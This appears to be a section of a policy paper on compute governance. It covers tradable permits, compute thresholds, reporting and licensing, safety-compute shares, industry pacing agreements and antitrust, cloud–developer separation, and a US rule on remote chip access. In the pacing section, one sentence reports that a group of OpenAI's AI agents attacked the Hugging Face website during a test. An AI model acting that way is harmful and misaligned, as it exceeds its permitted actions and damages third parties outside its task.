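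A government can divide a cap into permits that developers buy and sell. Permits can then move to the developers that value them most, without officials having to work out which those are. In *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984), Robert Hahn showed how a large firm can prevent this. In his model, only one firm is big enough to affect the permit price. The permits go to the firms that value them most only if the large firm starts with exactly as many as it will use. If it starts with more, it sells too few, to keep the price high, and if it starts with fewer, it buys too few, to keep the price low.

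Suppose there are 40 permits, and an integrated firm and a group of small developers serve different customers. Each side values one more permit at 60 minus the number it already uses. The best split is 20 each, at a price of 40. If the government gives the integrated firm all the permits, the firm sells only 13.3 of them, at 46.7 each. If the small developers get them all, the integrated firm buys only 13.3, at 33.3 each.

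The large firm in Hahn's model only wants to save money on permits. An integrated supplier may also want to keep permits away from a competitor. Suppose two developers sell the same service, both get compute at cost, and each unit of output causes harm of 30. The best total output is 50, so the government gives each developer 25 permits. The rival earns 750 by using its permits, but the integrated firm would gain 850 if the rival left the market. Both firms therefore gain if the integrated firm buys the rival's permits for 800. It then uses 40 permits and leaves 10 unused, and welfare falls by 50.

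Limiting how many permits one owner can hold would prevent this. If the cap were as tight as 20, the integrated firm would have no reason to leave permits unused, because even a monopolist would want 40. Buying out the rival would then change only who sells the service.

### Duties that begin at a threshold

Existing AI laws use compute mainly to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must then test for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

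A compute threshold exempts small developers, and developers can estimate before training whether they will exceed it. But compute only loosely indicates how dangerous a model is, and a more efficient training method can produce an equally capable model below the threshold.

Cheap internal compute also affects which developers stay below a threshold. Suppose a duty costs 100 and applies to any developer that uses more than 25 units of compute. An independent developer that pays 40 per unit and has a market to itself would use 30 units without the duty. Going from 25 units to 30 would add 25 to its profit, less than the duty costs, so it stops at 25. An integrated developer in a similar market gets compute at 20 per unit and would gain 225 by going from 25 units to 40, so it accepts the duty. The threshold reduces the independent developer's compute use but not the integrated developer's.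 That may be acceptable if the duty makes large projects much safer, but it widens the gap between the two developers.

An integrated company may also be able to divide its work among subsidiaries. SB 53 partly deals with this, because its strictest duties depend on revenue as well as compute, and it counts the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control). A cloud company that holds a minority stake without control would not count as an affiliate.

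### Reports and licences

A government that wants to limit dangerous research has to know what developers use their compute for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job it runs, including the chip-hours, type of work and model involved, and publish the share of its compute that goes to capability research. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% of compute goes to serving customers.

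Dean and Larsen accept that basic logs would not be reliable enough, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company allowed to use 20% for capability research could use about 26% without being detected. For an integrated supplier, auditors would also have to check that the company hadn't recorded its own research as a cloud customer's job.

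A licence goes further than a reporting requirement, because a developer can't train or release a model until an authority agrees. This could stop a dangerous model before it does harm, whereas a report may come too late. The main objection is that the fixed cost of getting a licence keeps new developers out.

That cost matters less if it is a fee. In the earlier free-entry example, four developers each spent 256 to enter. If a licence costs another 144, only three enter, and output falls from 64 to 60. At a harm of 10, welfare rises from 1,408 to 1,632 if the 144 is a fee paid to the government, but falls to 1,200 if developers spend it on paperwork. The fee raises welfare because the fourth developer's entry cost was mostly wasteful. However, an integrated supplier might benefit from a licensing rule, because it would have fewer competitors and still control the compute they need.

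### A required share of compute for safety

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a LessWrong post, ptd (2026) proposes that developers reserve 25% of their compute for safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, scores 169 according to the post. The 25% figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety. In ptd's view, the proposal is inadequate compared with plans that limit research to under 20% of compute, but companies might accept it and it would set a precedent.

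A common safety requirement would let developers do more safety work without falling behind their rivals, but it would cost an independent developer more than an integrated one. If 25% of compute must go to safety, every three units used for other work require one unit for safety. This adds 6.7 to the cost of each unit used for other work if an integrated developer gets compute at 20, and 20 if an independent developer pays 60. Giving independent developers a right to buy the required safety compute at cost would remove much of this disadvantage.

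The share is also a poor measure of safety, since it rose along with the risk of disaster in the earlier race example. A company that owns both a cloud and an AI lab could try to count its customers' safety work towards its own share, unless the rule covered only the lab.

### Slowing the frontier together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter about AI that automates AI research. They warn that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace, but they do not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories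 disagree about what should follow. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for external evaluators inside each company, joint limits among companies in democracies on the pace of progress, and talks with other governments. He cited the growing use of AI to build its successors, and a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the website Hugging Face during a test. He argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn far more about safety from today's models than from earlier ones.

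Critics reply that a slowdown would protect the leaders. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), a researcher whose institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic says that a freeze would let the owner of today's best model dominate the market. A co-founder of the developer Cohere adds that it would lock in the advantage of the labs with the most compute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues much the same and questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

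The cartel argument depends on what the companies agree to limit. If four developers in the running example agreed to cut their sales from 64 units to 40, the price would rise from 36 to 60 and their joint profit from 1,024 to 1,600. A limit on capability research need not raise prices, because under Dean and Larsen's plan developers could use the freed compute to serve more customers. The companies might still profit by spending less on the race, but society can gain from that too, as the earlier research-race example showed.

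American competition law may not distinguish the two clearly. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing joint-research exemptions give only partial protection. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. A law that covered every leading developer would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

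The main government response so far is voluntary. In late September, the White House signed a 308-word accord with leading companies, asking them to follow safety protocols and monitor their own progress. A former member of OpenAI's safety team told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was no substitute for law (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

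*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit both AI's self-improvement and its overall pace. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build a stronger one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

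If a developer finished a new model every eight weeks, a 14-day wait would cover a quarter of that time. With a 60-day wait, each model would have a successor before it could help with research. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want more than a slower pace and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports the proposed assessments but worries that companies could easily game them. The post also reports that evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access the labs promised.

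Ties to suppliers affect which form of pacing companies will accept. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon at least about $28 billion a year on average, or more than $3 billion every six weeks, whether or not it trains anything. Moving compute from research to customers therefore costs Anthropic much less than leaving it idle. A cloud company would also prefer that Anthropic move the compute, since its sales of compute would not fall.

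A cloud company that slowed its own research could rent the spare machines to a developer outside the agreement, and could even own shares in that developer. A limit on the pace of research would therefore have to apply to whoever uses the compute. Similarly, a waiting period would have to cover cloud companies that host another developer's model, because they could otherwise use the model for their own research during the wait.

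### Separation and equal access

Some competition advocates want to separate cloud companies from AI developers. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several ways to do this, including barring cloud companies from the market for general AI models and chip designers from investing in developers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that rules set in advance would work better than lawsuits brought after the damage is done, and that waiting gives the largest companies time to entrench themselves. They also consider equal-access rules and price regulation, which governments have long used for networks and utilities.

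Separation would remove a supplier's reason to favour its own developer, so regulators would not have to detect each case of favouritism. The effect of separation on safety is less clear. The table compares the foreclosure example with two remedies.

| Arrangement | Total output | Active developers | Right rate at h = 10 | Right rate at h = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated supplier, rival shut out | 40 | 1 | -60 | 40 |
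| Separate monopoly supplier, two developers | 26.7 | 2 | -130 | 20 |
| Integrated supplier must serve the rival at cost | 53.3 | 2 | -25 | 50 |

*Separation and equal access in the running example. Outputs are without a tax. Negative rates are subsidies.*

Separation restores the supplier's markup for both developers, so total compute use falls by a third even though one more developer is in the market. Without a tax, separation raises welfare only if the harm exceeds about 47 per unit. If the separated cloud business faced strong competition, compute would become cheaper and total use could rise. Forcing the integrated supplier to serve its rival at cost increases compute use in any case, so the optimal tax is higher or the optimal subsidy is lower.

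Both remedies also add a contestant to the race. In the earlier race models, more contestants usually increased the pressure to neglect safety, though cheaper compute could offset this if safety improved quickly enough with compute.

Separating suppliers from developers should make developers easier to monitor, because auditors could check a developer's records against its supplier's bills. Aguirre suggests that unbundling, which governments have done with electricity and railways, could help with this third-party reporting. But the developer would no longer have a parent company that could inspect its work and stop a dangerous project.

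An equal-access rule must do more than require equal prices. In the running example, the integrated supplier could charge both developers 60. Its own developer's payment would only move money within the company, so the company could still set that developer's output as if compute cost 20, and the rival would remain shut out. The regulator would therefore need to cap the price or make the supplier run its AI developer as a truly independent business.

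### The American rule on remote access

In November 2026, the American government began to regulate suppliers directly. The Commerce Department had long restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

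Under the new rule, which took effect on November 19, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% use, 750 chips would perform about 10^25 operations in a year, roughly the EU's threshold for a single model.

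The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre later starts renting more than the limit to restricted customers, its operator needs a licence, and operators that already do so have 90 days to get one. Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers customers that train models for restricted companies, and that a supplier counts as knowing about a prohibited use if the data centre won't provide information about its customers. But the limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones.

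Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. American cloud companies such as Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than local competitors can. If local clouds fall behind, independent developers there will have fewer alternatives to suppliers that also develop their own models. American ownership does not exempt a company from the rule on restricted customers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

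The case for the rule is that a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same company can rent them, and that a government can supervise data centres more easily than all their customers. WilmerHale says the limit is so low that many ordinary suppliers will have to check their customers. It is less than half of what an earlier rule let companies export without a licence. WilmerHale also says the Commerce Department may lack the legal authority to impose the rule, since it used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and a bill to extend its powers has not become law.

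The rule targets customers by nationality, so it doesn't restrict an equally dangerous project by an American developer. As long as chips are scarce, other developers will probably rent most of the capacity that Chinese companies give up, so total compute use may hardly fall.
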